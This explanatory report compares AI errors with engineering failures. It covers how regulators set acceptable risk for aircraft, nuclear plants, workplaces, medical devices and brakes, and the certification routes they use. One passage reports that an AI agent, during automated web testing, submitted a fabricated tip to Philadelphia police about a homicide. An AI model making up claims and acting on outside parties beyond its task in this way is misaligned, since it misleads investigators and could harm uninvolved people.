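# AI errors and safety-critical engineering failures: how regulators certify products that sometimes fail, and whether AI should be certified the same way

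## What is being compared when an AI error is likened to a brake failure?

Regulators of cars, aircraft and medical devices assume that some of the products they let onto the market will fail. They decide how much risk a product may carry, what evidence its maker must produce, and who checks that evidence. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, also make mistakes. Since chatbots came into wide use, engineers, executives and politicians have argued over whether to judge those mistakes by the standards for engineered products.

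When a chatbot makes something up, people say that it "hallucinates". In 2023, Anton Dahbura, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, remarked that if a car's accelerator did the equivalent, they would call it a failure. The word matters because failure has a definite meaning in engineering, and a maker whose product fails usually has to find the cause and may be held responsible for the damage.

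### Two arguments from one comparison

People use the comparison to argue for opposite policies. The restrictive argument is that no regulator would let a company sell brakes that failed as often as AI systems do, so companies should not be free to sell AI that fails that often. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, made a similar argument to the BBC in October 2026, saying, "Right now, your washing machine is subject to more safety rules than AI." Constantin reported in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK* (2026) that Smith wants an emergency brake on AI that controls critical infrastructure, a legal duty to report incidents and, most importantly, a decision on whether government evaluators should sign off the most advanced models before release. Others prefer a more alarming comparison. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and a former safety lead at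 OpenAI have both compared AI to nuclear power stations, according to Chen (2026) in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*.

Smith's version of the comparison, unlike the one about brakes, does not depend on how often AI goes wrong. A washing machine has to meet safety rules whether its model breaks down constantly or hardly ever. Smith's complaint is that nobody outside the company had to check the AI system, and a developer would not answer it by showing that the system errs very rarely.

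The permissive argument starts from the fact that brakes fail too. Isaac Ben-Israel, an Israeli security scholar, made the argument about cars as a whole in *The impossible standard we're setting for artificial intelligence*, published in The Jerusalem Post in November 2026. Cars have always killed people, and still do after a century of seat belts, airbags and better roads. Society accepted the remaining deaths in return for the benefits of transport, on condition that efforts to reduce them continued. On this view, demanding proof that AI is absolutely safe amounts to demanding that the technology stop.

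Wittasek (2026) recalls in *The Car Was Sold as Freedom. AI Was Sold With a Warning* how the legal scholar Guido Calabresi used to illustrate the underlying bargain to first-year law students. He asked whether they would accept a gift from a malicious deity that would make people's lives easier, in exchange for the deaths of a thousand young people, picked by lot, every year. Almost every student refused, and Calabresi then asked how the gift differed from the automobile.

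These two arguments conflict less than they seem to. The permissive argument refutes the demand for zero failures, but product regulators do not make that demand, and neither did Smith. Ben-Israel wants limits on what AI systems can access, monitoring of their behaviour and clear responsibility when something goes wrong. The remaining dispute is over how much evidence a developer should have to produce, whether it must do so before or after release, and who should judge it.

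### What engineers mean by failure

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) follows an international standard in defining failure more narrowly than ordinary speech, where it means anything that goes wrong. Under the standard, a failure is the end of a system's ability to perform a required function, or its inability to perform within specified limits. A kettle that boils water has still failed if its maker specified that it would switch itself off and it does not. Its owner's dislike of the colour is not a failure. The definition only works if somebody has written down in advance what the product must do. For a brake, that requirement is a distance within which the car must stop from a given speed.

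A failure rate is meaningless without its unit. Suppose one toaster fails once in 1,000 uses and another fails once in 1,000 hours of use. If each use takes two minutes, 1,000 uses take about 33 hours, so the second toaster is about thirty times more reliable, even though both rates could be described as "one in a thousand".

Transport statistics need the same care. US roads saw 1.19 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2024, a figure cited in Defant's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* (2026). The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) puts the fatality risk for commercial jets in 2022 at 0.11 per million sectors (flights from take-off to landing). At that rate, a person who flew every day would go roughly 25,000 years before a fatal accident. The two numbers can't be compared directly without knowing how far the flights went. Both also count deaths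 rather than failures. A brake line that bursts in a garage is a failure even though it kills no one, and a drunk driver can kill someone in a car that works perfectly. A similar mismatch affects the popular contrast between AI that is 97 percent accurate and aircraft systems that are allowed to fail catastrophically only once in a billion flight hours, since the first figure is measured per answer and the second per hour.

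The committee defines risk as the combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. Residual risk is what remains after the maker has applied every safety measure. People still fall off stepladders that have non-slip feet, a locking brace and a warning label, for instance. Under these definitions, a product is safe when its residual risk is lower than the acceptable risk, which is the level society will accept in return for the benefits. The committee calls this level "tolerable" and stresses that it varies with context. For example, the Wright brothers took risks that airline passengers today would not accept.

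Failures also differ in their origin, which is the first difficulty in comparing them with AI errors. A light bulb burns out because its filament wears away. Nobody can predict when a particular bulb will fail, but records of thousands of similar bulbs give a good estimate of how many will fail in a year. Engineers call this a random failure. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in design, specification or code, and recurs whenever the same conditions recur. For example, if the programmer of a digital calendar forgot about leap years, every copy works correctly for years and then shows the wrong date on 29 February. Keeping a spare protects against a burnt-out bulb but not against the calendar's error, because the second copy contains the same mistake.

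Khlaaf points out that software failures are systematic, so techniques that assume random hardware breakdowns are poor at finding them. Regulators of software therefore look mainly at how developers specified, wrote and tested it. An AI model is software, so its errors are systematic too, even though a chatbot can seem random when it answers the same question differently on two occasions.

### Part, system or operator

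A brake pad is a part, the car is a system and the driver is its operator. Even a careful driver can do little about a burst brake line, but reliable parts don't guarantee safety either, because the driver may still brake too late. Harm can also occur when nothing has broken. Ordinary cruise control, for example, will hold its set speed in a sudden downpour. A separate standard for road vehicles, ISO 21448, covers situations like this, in which a system works as designed but meets conditions beyond its abilities.

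AI is hard to place in this scheme because a model can fill any of the three roles. It is a part when it runs inside a car's camera, more or less the entire product when it is sold as a chatbot, and does the work of an operator when it drives a taxi or fills in web forms for somebody. Dahbura's accelerator is a part, Ben-Israel's car is a system, and Defant calls the human driver "the control group".

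The choice matters because societies hold the three to very different standards. A teenager may drive after what Wittasek calls "a short test", and most drivers keep their licences despite many mistakes. Comparing AI with a driver therefore sets a more lenient standard than comparing it with a brake. When a machine replaces a driver, the lenient comparison is the relevant one, and the evidence for the machine can be strong. According to Waymo figures cited in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026), the company's driverless taxis had 94 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers on the same roads, over more than 220 million miles. These are the company's own numbers, though Slotkin adds that peer-reviewed analyses have reached similar conclusions.

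Road deaths are weaker evidence of how much failure people tolerate in products generally. The United States had 39,254 road deaths in 2024, and Defant's examples of the causes are drivers who text, drink or fall asleep. The total shows how much human error Americans tolerate, so it is very weak evidence of how much brake failure they would tolerate.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has in effect proposed treating AI as a part of a product. According to *Regulate the products* (Stanciuc, 2026), he argued that lawmakers should regulate products and not approach AI as they approach social media. This can work for a model inside a car or a scanner, where regulators already examine the finished product. It is harder to apply to general-purpose AI, which buyers can use in many ways its maker never listed. Khlaaf argues that without a description of the conditions in which such a model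 is meant to operate, it has too many possible applications for anyone to evaluate its risks.

### How products legally reach the market

The most demanding route is official approval, in which a government agency examines the evidence and grants permission. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration does this for new airliner designs and the Food and Drug Administration does it for the riskiest medical devices. In third-party assessment, an independent body authorised by the government checks the evidence instead, as with many medical devices in the European Union. Both are forms of certification before sale. Self-certification requires less in advance, because the maker declares that its product meets the rules and the regulator checks afterwards. Under all three routes, regulators can intervene later, for example by grounding an aircraft type or ordering a recall.

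Neither argument describes this system quite accurately. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, brakes included, so no US official has to approve a brake before it goes on sale. The prospect of recalls, penalties and lawsuits deters carmakers from selling bad ones. Smith's examples also face different levels of oversight. An airliner needs official approval, but in the European Union the maker of a washing machine can generally rely on its own declaration that the product meets the rules. A rule that treated AI like a washing machine would therefore fall well short of requiring government approval. Britain currently has a looser arrangement for the most advanced models. Its AI Security Institute tests them before release under voluntary agreements, according to Reuters' *Microsoft president says milk faces more regulation than AI* (2026), and its AI minister has said that Britain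 would consider regulation if this proved insufficient.

### What an AI error can be

The simplest AI error is a wrong classification, such as when a camera system labels a pedestrian as a signpost. A correct answer exists, so testers can count the mistakes, and the engineering definition of failure applies fairly well.

When a chatbot invents a fact, it may not breach any written limit, because developers rarely specify which questions a chatbot must answer correctly. The user may also miss the error. A driver knows at once when the brake pedal sinks to the floor, but the authoritative style of a made-up answer may lead the user to trust it, according to *New sources of inaccuracy*, a framework for studying such errors.

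The third possibility is a harmful action by an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages in an automated test. It reached a police page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and submitted a tip claiming to recall someone "matching the description", though the page contained no description. Anthropic had forbidden the model to send anything destructive, give out personal data, buy things, or open or log in to accounts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes a report in which the company acknowledged that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions".

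This may not have been a failure in the strict sense, since the model arguably stayed within the limits it had. Khlaaf distinguishes safety from meeting a specification. A system can do what its designers asked and still cause harm, so engineers have to look for hazards separately from checking that it meets its specification. The fault here lay at least partly in the instructions, which makes this case closer to the calendar example than to the light bulb.

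Developers often say that nobody can guarantee an AI system to be free of errors, which is equally true of kettles, ladders and brakes. The National Academies committee states that "there is no perfect safety". The lack of a guarantee therefore neither excuses AI from certification nor shows that it is unfit for sale. The comparison has to be settled on other grounds, starting with whether anyone can measure the error rate. This looks feasible for a classifier with known conditions of use, but for an agent acting freely on the web, it is unclear what one would count.

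Another consideration is whether the harm can be contained when an error does occur. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, some Waymo cars stopped at dark intersections because their designers had programmed them to stop and request help when uncertain. They obstructed traffic, but none crashed. No investigator received the false tip either, but that case is less reassuring because the police department's filter, not Anthropic's, sent it to spam. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

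Someone also has to decide what level of risk is acceptable. Huang would leave the decision to release a product largely to companies, under the threat of civil and possibly criminal liability, and he supports outside safety auditors. "If your product is not ready to ship, don't ship the product," he told the journalist Ezra Klein, in an interview described in *Don't ship the product* (Dina, 2026). Klein replied by citing a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies wrote that competition puts each firm under intense pressure not to slow down on its own. If they are right, developers are badly placed to judge when their own products are ready.

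## How do regulators decide how much remaining risk is acceptable?

Aviation and nuclear regulators have set numerical targets. British workplace law combines loose upper limits with a duty to keep reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost far more than it is worth. Railway engineers compare a new system with the existing one, and medical regulators weigh harm against benefit to patients. Lawmakers have begun to judge driverless cars against a good human driver. The choice of method can decide whether a product reaches the market.

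### Aviation's one-in-a-billion target

Aviation has the best-known absolute target. If a failure would probably destroy an airliner, regulators expect its probability to be about one in a billion per flight hour (10⁻⁹) or less. The figure goes back to the certification of the supersonic airliner Concorde in the 1960s, as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recounts in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for manufacturers. British regulators reached it in four steps:

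1. They estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours (10⁻⁶).
2. They attributed roughly a tenth of these accidents to the design of the aircraft's systems, which gave a rate of about one per 10 million hours (10⁻⁷).
3. They decided that all of Concorde's potentially catastrophic system failures, added together, should be no more frequent than that.
4. Adding up every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share: 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹.

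The accident rate and the one-tenth share are rough historical observations. The requirement that a new aircraft be no worse than its predecessors was a policy choice. The figure of one hundred failures was a convention, since nobody had counted them. If a design really had 300, each exactly as likely as the limit allowed, its systems would cause accidents three times as often as the regulators intended.

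The aviation magazine Vertical starts the derivation from a different accident rate, about four per million flight hours worldwide in the 1970s. A tenth of that is four per 10 million hours, and by this account regulators lowered the target to one per 10 million because they wanted new aircraft to be safer than old ones. The two versions start from accident rates that differ by a factor of four but reach the same target, so accident records alone can't have determined it.

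The figure applies to each type of catastrophic failure separately, though people who quote it often apply it to the whole aircraft. In a fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year, a given catastrophic failure would occur about once in 330 years at the permitted rate. If all hundred types of failure occurred at that rate, the fleet would lose an aircraft to one of them about every three years.

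The FAA allows less serious failures to happen more often. A failure that slightly increases the crew's workload may occur about once in 1,000 flight hours, and one that could kill a small number of passengers about once in 10 million. The agency also warns against relying on the arithmetic alone. As a rule, no single failure may be able to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ isn't enough either if experience shows that the failure can happen. The FAA has kept Concorde's values because aircraft built with them, together with fail-safe design and engineering judgement, have proved acceptably safe in service, which is now a better justification for the values than their original derivation.

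An absolute target applies equally to every manufacturer, and outsiders can understand it. But it doesn't account for the cost of further improvement or the product's benefits, and it gives manufacturers no reason to improve a design that already meets it.

### The US nuclear safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided how much risk to accept from nuclear plants by comparing it with risks people already face. American law had long required "adequate protection" of the public from nuclear plants without defining it. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission urged the NRC to explain how safe it wanted reactors to be. In 1986 the agency adopted two qualitative goals. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual, and their risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of other viable ways of generating electricity.

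The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, describes how the agency turned "no significant additional risk" into numerical limits. For people within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of their risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes. At the time, accidents killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year and cancer about 20 in 10,000. Taking 0.1 percent of those rates gives annual limits of 1 in 2 million for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 for cancer.

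The 0.1 percent is a judgement applied to observed death rates, and the NRC conceded that a risk above that level would not necessarily be significant. The radius was also a choice. An earlier version of the cancer goal used 50 miles, which would have averaged the risk over many people who live far from the plant.

Because the health effects of an accident are hard to predict, the NRC added simpler benchmarks. Damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large release of radioactive material less than once in a million. For 100 reactors, the core-damage benchmark would permit about one such accident per century. The NRC adopted the other benchmark before defining a large release. When its staff tried to define one, they found that any definition would make the benchmark several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was meant to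 represent. In 1993 they recommended that the agency stop trying to define the term.

The NRC uses these goals to check whether its regulations as a whole are strict enough. It does not use them to license individual reactors, because in 1990 it judged that the uncertainties in risk calculations were too large.

### As low as reasonably practicable

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, combines fixed limits with a duty to keep improving. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it divides risks into three regions. It normally treats an annual risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as unacceptable whatever the benefits. It treats an annual risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, people may tolerate the risk for the sake of the benefits, provided the company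 keeps it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE still uses this framework, with the same principles.

The upper limits rarely matter in practice. The annual risk of death for British construction workers in 1999/2000 was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. Most of the work is therefore done by the duty to reduce risk further. Since a court case in 1949, Edwards v National Coal Board, a company may reject a practicable safety measure only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. As a formula, the company must adopt the measure unless

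cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor.

HSE's nuclear inspectors have used, as a starting point, a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. The factor favours safety, because a company may have to buy a measure that costs more than the harm it is expected to prevent.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. HSE valued a prevented death at about £1.34 million in 2003 and injuries at smaller sums. Multiplying the casualties by these values, the annual probability and the 25 years gives an expected benefit of £9,283 from eliminating the risk. With a disproportion factor of 10, it might be reasonable to expect the company to spend up to about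 £93,000. This is small relative to the value of 20 lives because the chance of an explosion over the 25 years is only 1 in 4,000.

One weakness is that HSE has no formula for when disproportion becomes "gross", so inspectors must judge each case. Another is that the company usually supplies the estimates, and some may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. To limit abuse, HSE does not let companies use such calculations to avoid established good practice or to justify an intolerable risk.

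American nuclear regulation has a similar principle for radiation doses, "as low as reasonably achievable". In July 2026 the NRC proposed to remove it (Zhang, 2026, *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*). Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) that the change would expose people to more radiation "just to save the nuclear industry money". The dispute is over whether a company that already meets a fixed limit should have to keep spending to reduce the risk.

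### Comparison with existing systems, benefits and human performance

Railway engineers often avoid absolute numbers. Under the French principle GAMAB ("globally at least as good"), the total risk of a new system must not exceed that of an equivalent existing one. "Globally" means that only the total counts, so a driverless metro may have more accidents at its doors than the old trains if it has correspondingly fewer collisions. The Concorde regulators used the same idea when they decided that new aircraft should be no worse than old ones. But the test needs a well-documented existing system, and it carries over whatever level of risk people put up with in the past, so a country with dangerous railways could use it to justify building another dangerous one.

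Medical regulators weigh a product's risks against its benefits. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a high-risk device if its probable benefits to health outweigh its probable harms. A treatment that kills 1 patient in 100 may therefore be acceptable for a cancer that would otherwise kill half of them, but not for hay fever. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, leaves manufacturers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk. Benefits and harms are often hard to compare because they lack a common unit. Two patients can reasonably disagree about whether walking without pain is worth a 1 percent chance of a stroke. A device can also pass the FDA's test even if a safer one is already on sale.

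The obvious safety benchmark for a machine that takes over a human task is a human doing the same task. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which self-driving vehicles are to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That is a higher standard than the average driver, because crash statistics include people who were drunk, tired or texting. It is also harder to apply, since nobody keeps separate statistics for careful and competent drivers. Comparing total deaths could also hide greater danger to some groups, because self-driving cars could halve the total while killing more cyclists.

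### How one device can pass and fail

Suppose a company invents an insulin pump that decides by itself how much to inject. It gives each user 1,000 doses a year, and one dose in 50 million is a fatal overdose. Each user therefore has a 1 in 50,000 chance of dying from an overdose each year. If 2 million people use the pump, about 40 of them die this way every year.

Suppose also that the pump prevents 400 deaths a year from badly controlled diabetes. An older pump, which makes the user confirm every dose, causes fatal overdoses at half the rate. Careful patients who calculate their own doses have a 1 in 20,000 annual risk of a fatal overdose. An extra sensor would halve the new pump's overdoses and cost £20 per user per year.

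| Test | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 death in 10 million doses | 1 in 50 million | Pass |
| At most 1 death per million users a year | 20 per million | Fail |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Sensor costs £40 million a year and prevents 20 deaths, valued at £26.7 million | Fail without the sensor |
| No worse than the existing pump | 1 in 50,000 a year against 1 in 100,000 | Fail |
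| Benefit outweighs risk | 400 deaths prevented, 40 caused | Pass |
| Safer than a competent human | 1 in 50,000 a year against 1 in 20,000 | Pass |

The two fixed targets give opposite results because one is based on doses and the other on people. The sensor would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test because it costs 1.5 times the value of preventing the deaths, using HSE's 2003 figures. But the company would still have to fit it, because a disproportion factor of 2 means it could refuse only if the sensor cost more than twice that value. The comparison with the older pump depends on whether the regulator counts only overdoses or also deaths from diabetes. The new pump causes more overdoses, but it could still be safer overall if it prevents many more deaths from diabetes.

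The three ways of expressing the pump's risk are useful for different decisions. A patient deciding whether to use it needs the risk per person, while a health ministry also needs the expected number of deaths. If sales doubled, deaths would rise to 80 a year, but no user would be in greater danger. The risk per dose is mainly useful to engineers, and it can mislead anyone who forgets how many doses people take.

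Some people can also face a much higher risk than the average. HSE reported that gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in Great Britain in the late 1990s, which is within its broadly acceptable region. HSE still took action, partly because some landlords avoided simple safety checks and put their tenants at greater risk.

The public reacts differently to 40 separate overdoses than to a faulty software update that kills 40 people in one night. HSE has a separate limit for disasters at major industrial sites. It considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if such an accident is estimated to happen more than once in 5,000 years. HSE based this limit on the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee proposed giving extra weight to large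 accidents by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2. One accident that killed 100 people would then have counted as much as about 250 separate deaths.

### Which risks people accept

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable risk from behaviour by comparing the death rates per hour of various activities with estimates of their economic benefits. People seemed to accept risks from voluntary activities, such as skiing, about 1,000 times as great as those from imposed hazards with similar benefits. HSE's limit for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them is also stricter than its limit for workers, but only by a factor of ten.

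The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues questioned this method in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). People may put up with a risk because they don't know about it or have no alternative, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what they find acceptable. The researchers asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The members generally considered current risks too high. They would accept greater risks from more beneficial activities, but their answers also depended on factors such as how familiar, controllable and dreaded the risk was. The sample was small and unrepresentative, but the objection to Starr's method holds regardless of the survey. That objection also weakens the claim that society has accepted today's road deaths, since most people have little choice about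 sharing the roads with cars.

Research on whether people demand more safety from AI than from humans has mostly concerned driving. In a survey of 499 people published in 2019, Peng Liu and colleagues found that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be equally tolerable. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) reviews later work with similar findings. In a 2020 experiment, matching human safety was far from enough for people to accept an AI driver. A 2019 study suggests this is partly because most people think they drive better than average, so telling them that a car is safer than the average driver does not persuade them that it is safer than they are.

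The 2026 paper also notes that most studies measure how dangerous people think self-driving cars are, but few measure how dangerous they think the human drivers around them are. This may matter, because a 2018 study found that pedestrians and cyclists viewed self-driving cars more favourably than regular drivers did. These surveys cover attitudes to only one technology, so they are weak evidence of what people would require of other AI systems, such as one that reads medical scans.

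Even if people do want self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers, regulators shouldn't necessarily require it. If a car is already twice as safe as human drivers, holding it back until it is five times as safe means people will die in crashes it could have prevented. But pedestrians do not choose to share the road with it, and if Fischhoff and colleagues are right, people can legitimately care about features of a risk such as whether they chose it.

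### Whether to put a number on it

Critics often object that numerical targets make value judgements look like engineering. A probability of 10⁻⁹ looks like a measurement, and few passengers know that it depends on the assumption that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures. The NRC's 0.1 percent is likewise an opinion about what counts as significant, expressed as a calculation. Once the number is in a technical standard, the people who bear the risk may find it hard to take part in the debate about it.

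Those who favour numbers reply that a regulator makes the same judgement when it simply declares a product safe, and that the public can at least contest a stated figure. When HSE published its first account of tolerable nuclear risks in 1988, it knew that some people thought public discussion would only provoke objections. HSE responded that many people were already worried about such risks and deserved accurate information about them, including how industry controls them.

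Published figures can expose disagreements that would otherwise stay hidden. In 1980, the NRC's advisory committee proposed spending up to $5 million to prevent an early death but only $1 million to prevent a delayed death from cancer. HSE's checklist instead values preventing a cancer death at twice as much as preventing another death. Both positions are defensible, since a delayed death costs fewer years of life but cancer can involve long suffering. Exposing such disagreements is a good reason to publish targets, but only if regulators publish their reasoning too. People usually quote the one-in-a-billion figure without the reasoning behind it, which gives critics very little to argue with.

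AI usually has no official number to contest. According to Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in nuclear energy, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals, while AI relies mainly on developers governing themselves. Researchers have proposed thresholds for AI catastrophes, but *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major jurisdiction has publicly set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI. The paper argues that neither engineers nor companies certifying themselves should set those rates, and calls for public deliberation. It also notes that tasks such as emergency response and urgent medical triage, which used to depend on human instinct, have no agreed failure rate and no historical accident record from which to derive one, a difficulty aviation did not have to the same degree.

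## How are brakes and aircraft systems certified when their parts are known to fail?

Pressing the brake pedal in a car pushes pistons into a cylinder full of fluid. The pressure travels through narrow pipes to the wheels, where it squeezes pads against discs. With a single set of pipes, a leak anywhere would release the pressure everywhere, and the pedal would sink to the floor. Carmakers therefore divide the system into two circuits, each with its own piston, pipes and fluid, so that if one leaks, the pedal still works the other. One circuit may serve the front wheels and the other the rear, or each may serve one front wheel and the diagonally opposite rear wheel.

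### Stopping a car with a burst brake pipe

The US brake standard for cars and light trucks, FMVSS 135, has no limit on how often a brake pipe may burst. It limits how far the car may travel before stopping after one has burst. The current text, eCFR's *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems*, sets these maximum distances for a stop from 100 km/h:

| Condition of the car | Maximum stopping distance |
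|---|---|
| Everything working | 70 m |
| Antilock system failed | 85 m |
| Everything working, but brakes hot from repeated use | 89 m |
| Device that balances front and rear braking failed | 110 m |
| One hydraulic circuit failed | 168 m |
| Power assistance failed | 168 m |

The standard also has formulas for cars that cannot reach 100 km/h, which show how the stopping distances are calculated. At V km/h, an intact car must stop within 0.10V + 0.0060V² metres, and a car with a failed circuit within 0.10V + 0.0158V² metres. The first term allows a little over a third of a second for the brakes to take hold. The second is the distance the car then needs to stop at a steady deceleration of 6.43 metres per second squared if it is intact, or 2.44 if a circuit has failed.

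UNECE's *UN Regulation No 13-H* (2023), which applies to passenger cars and small vans in Europe and many other countries, sets the same two decelerations and therefore the same limits of 70 and 168 metres. The match is deliberate, since the 1995 rule in which NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, created FMVSS 135 was partly about harmonisation with European rules. UN Regulation 13 covers trucks, buses and trailers.

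A car that only just meets the 168-metre limit for a failed circuit is still travelling at about 79 km/h when it passes the 70-metre point where the intact car has stopped. Regulators have accepted that some drivers with a burst pipe will hit something they would otherwise have missed, but they do not accept a car that loses all its brakes when one pipe bursts.

To check a car against the 168-metre limit, testers create a leak in one brake circuit and wait for the warning lamp to come on. A driver then makes four stops on a dry road with good grip, pressing the pedal with at most 500 newtons of force, about the weight of a 50-kilogram person. The testers repair the circuit and repeat the process with the other. The car passes if at least one stop in each set is short enough. The test shows whether the car can stop within the limit after a leak, but not how often leaks happen.

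The warning lamp is as important as the second circuit, because a driver who doesn't know that one circuit has failed may keep driving for months, until a leak in the other leaves the car with no brakes. Under FMVSS 135, the lamp must stay on for as long as the fault lasts, and the driver must be able to check that the lamp works. The UN regulation rules out any automatic backup that could fail unnoticed.

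American carmakers may sell a car without a split brake system. Such a car must stop within 168 metres ten times in a row after a failure, sound an alarm and flash the words "STOP—BRAKE FAILURE". The standard sets the required result and lets the manufacturer choose the design.

This protection has limits. The UN regulation assumes that only one failure happens at a time. It also lists parts that authorities need not treat as liable to break, including the pedal and the master cylinder (which turns force on the pedal into fluid pressure), provided that they are amply strong and easy to reach for maintenance. FMVSS 135 similarly excludes a fracture of a housing that both circuits share. A car can therefore have a few parts that would disable all its main brakes if they broke. Regulators rely on the strength of these parts because a second pedal would be impractical.

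### Self-certification, recall and type approval

American carmakers certify their own cars, but NHTSA buys some models from dealers and tests them. If a carmaker discovers that its cars breach a standard or have a defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk, it must tell NHTSA within five working days. It must then recall the cars, which means notifying the owners and fixing the cars for free. NHTSA can order a recall if the company refuses.

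The second ground for a recall covers faults that the standard misses. If a model's brake pipes rusted through after three years, each car might still stop within 168 metres on its remaining circuit, but NHTSA could treat the rust as a defect. In 2024, for example, BMW recalled about 1.5 million cars worldwide because of a faulty brake unit from its supplier Continental, although Continental said the affected cars could still brake in a fallback mode.

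There is no official number of failures that makes a defect. In 2015, NHTSA closed a five-year investigation into rusting brake pipes on older General Motors trucks without a recall, because it considered rust at that age a matter of wear and maintenance. Recalls also come late, because somebody first has to notice a pattern of failures, which may already have injured people. Some owners never bring their cars in for repair. But a recall can correct a fault that takes years to appear, which no test of a new car would reveal.

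In Europe, a carmaker needs approval before it can sell a model. It sends the approval authority a description of the vehicle, a list of the brake components and detailed drawings, and submits a representative car to an independent test organisation. If the car passes, the authority approves the type, and every car of that type carries an approval mark. The authority can later check that production cars still match the approved type. If they don't, it can withdraw the approval, and Europe also has recalls.

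The stopping distances are the same, so the two systems differ mainly in who checks them and when. A demand to "regulate AI like cars" could refer to either system.

The European check is more demanding for electronics because a computer that controls the brakes can fail in far more ways than anyone could try on a test track, where a tester can simply cut a pipe and measure what happens. An annex to Regulation 13-H on complex electronic controls therefore requires the carmaker to explain how the system works, the physical limits within which it can keep control, and how it stays safe after a fault. The annex suggests that the system could keep partly running, hand over to a separate backup, or switch off the advanced function. In each case the driver must be warned. EUR-Lex's text of Regulation 13 has a similar annex for heavy vehicles.

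The carmaker must also analyse how the system will behave after each fault that could affect control or safety. The authority can then feed false signals into individual units to imitate internal faults, and compare the system's reaction with the analysis. For software, the carmaker must outline the structure, identify the design methods and tools used, and be ready to show some evidence of how it worked out the system's logic.

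This annex is closer than the stopping test to what people have in mind for AI, but it is much less precise. It sets no performance figures for the electronics themselves. An examiner can try only a sample of faults, mostly ones the carmaker has thought of, so the value of the approval depends on how complete the carmaker's list is.

### How engineers grade a hazard

Carmakers usually build that list with the help of ISO 26262, an international standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. It is voluntary, but regulators and courts can treat it as evidence of good practice. Engineers begin with a hazard, such as a total loss of braking, and give it three scores:

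- **Severity** runs from 1 for light or moderate injuries to 3 for injuries that people may not survive.
- **Exposure** runs from 1 to 4 and measures how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. A score of 4 means more than a tenth of driving time.
- **Controllability** runs from 1, if nearly every driver could avoid the harm, to 3, if fewer than nine in ten could.

The standard combines the scores in a table, which is equivalent to adding them up. A total of 10 gives grade D, the strictest, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below 7, ordinary quality control is enough. Losing all braking in normal traffic scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 and gets grade D. If a fault could only cause a crash while the car was towing a trailer, which most cars rarely do, the exposure score might fall to 2, which would lower the grade to B.

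At grade D, random hardware failures should cause the hazard less than once in 100 million hours of operation (10⁻⁸ per hour). If a million cars each drove 400 hours a year and only just met this limit, about four of them would fail this way every year. The limit covers only random hardware failures. For systematic failures, the grade determines how rigorously engineers must specify, build and check the system.

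Controllability is the weakest of the three scores because it depends on a judgement about how drivers will react. The carmaker usually makes that judgement itself, and an optimistic view of drivers lowers the grade. A driverless car has nobody to react to a fault or a warning lamp. According to Automotive Testing Technology International, a proposed amendment to FMVSS 135 would drop the requirement for physical controls in driverless vehicles built without them, but keep the stopping distances. Such a vehicle would need to respond automatically to a failed circuit, because no driver could decide to pull over.

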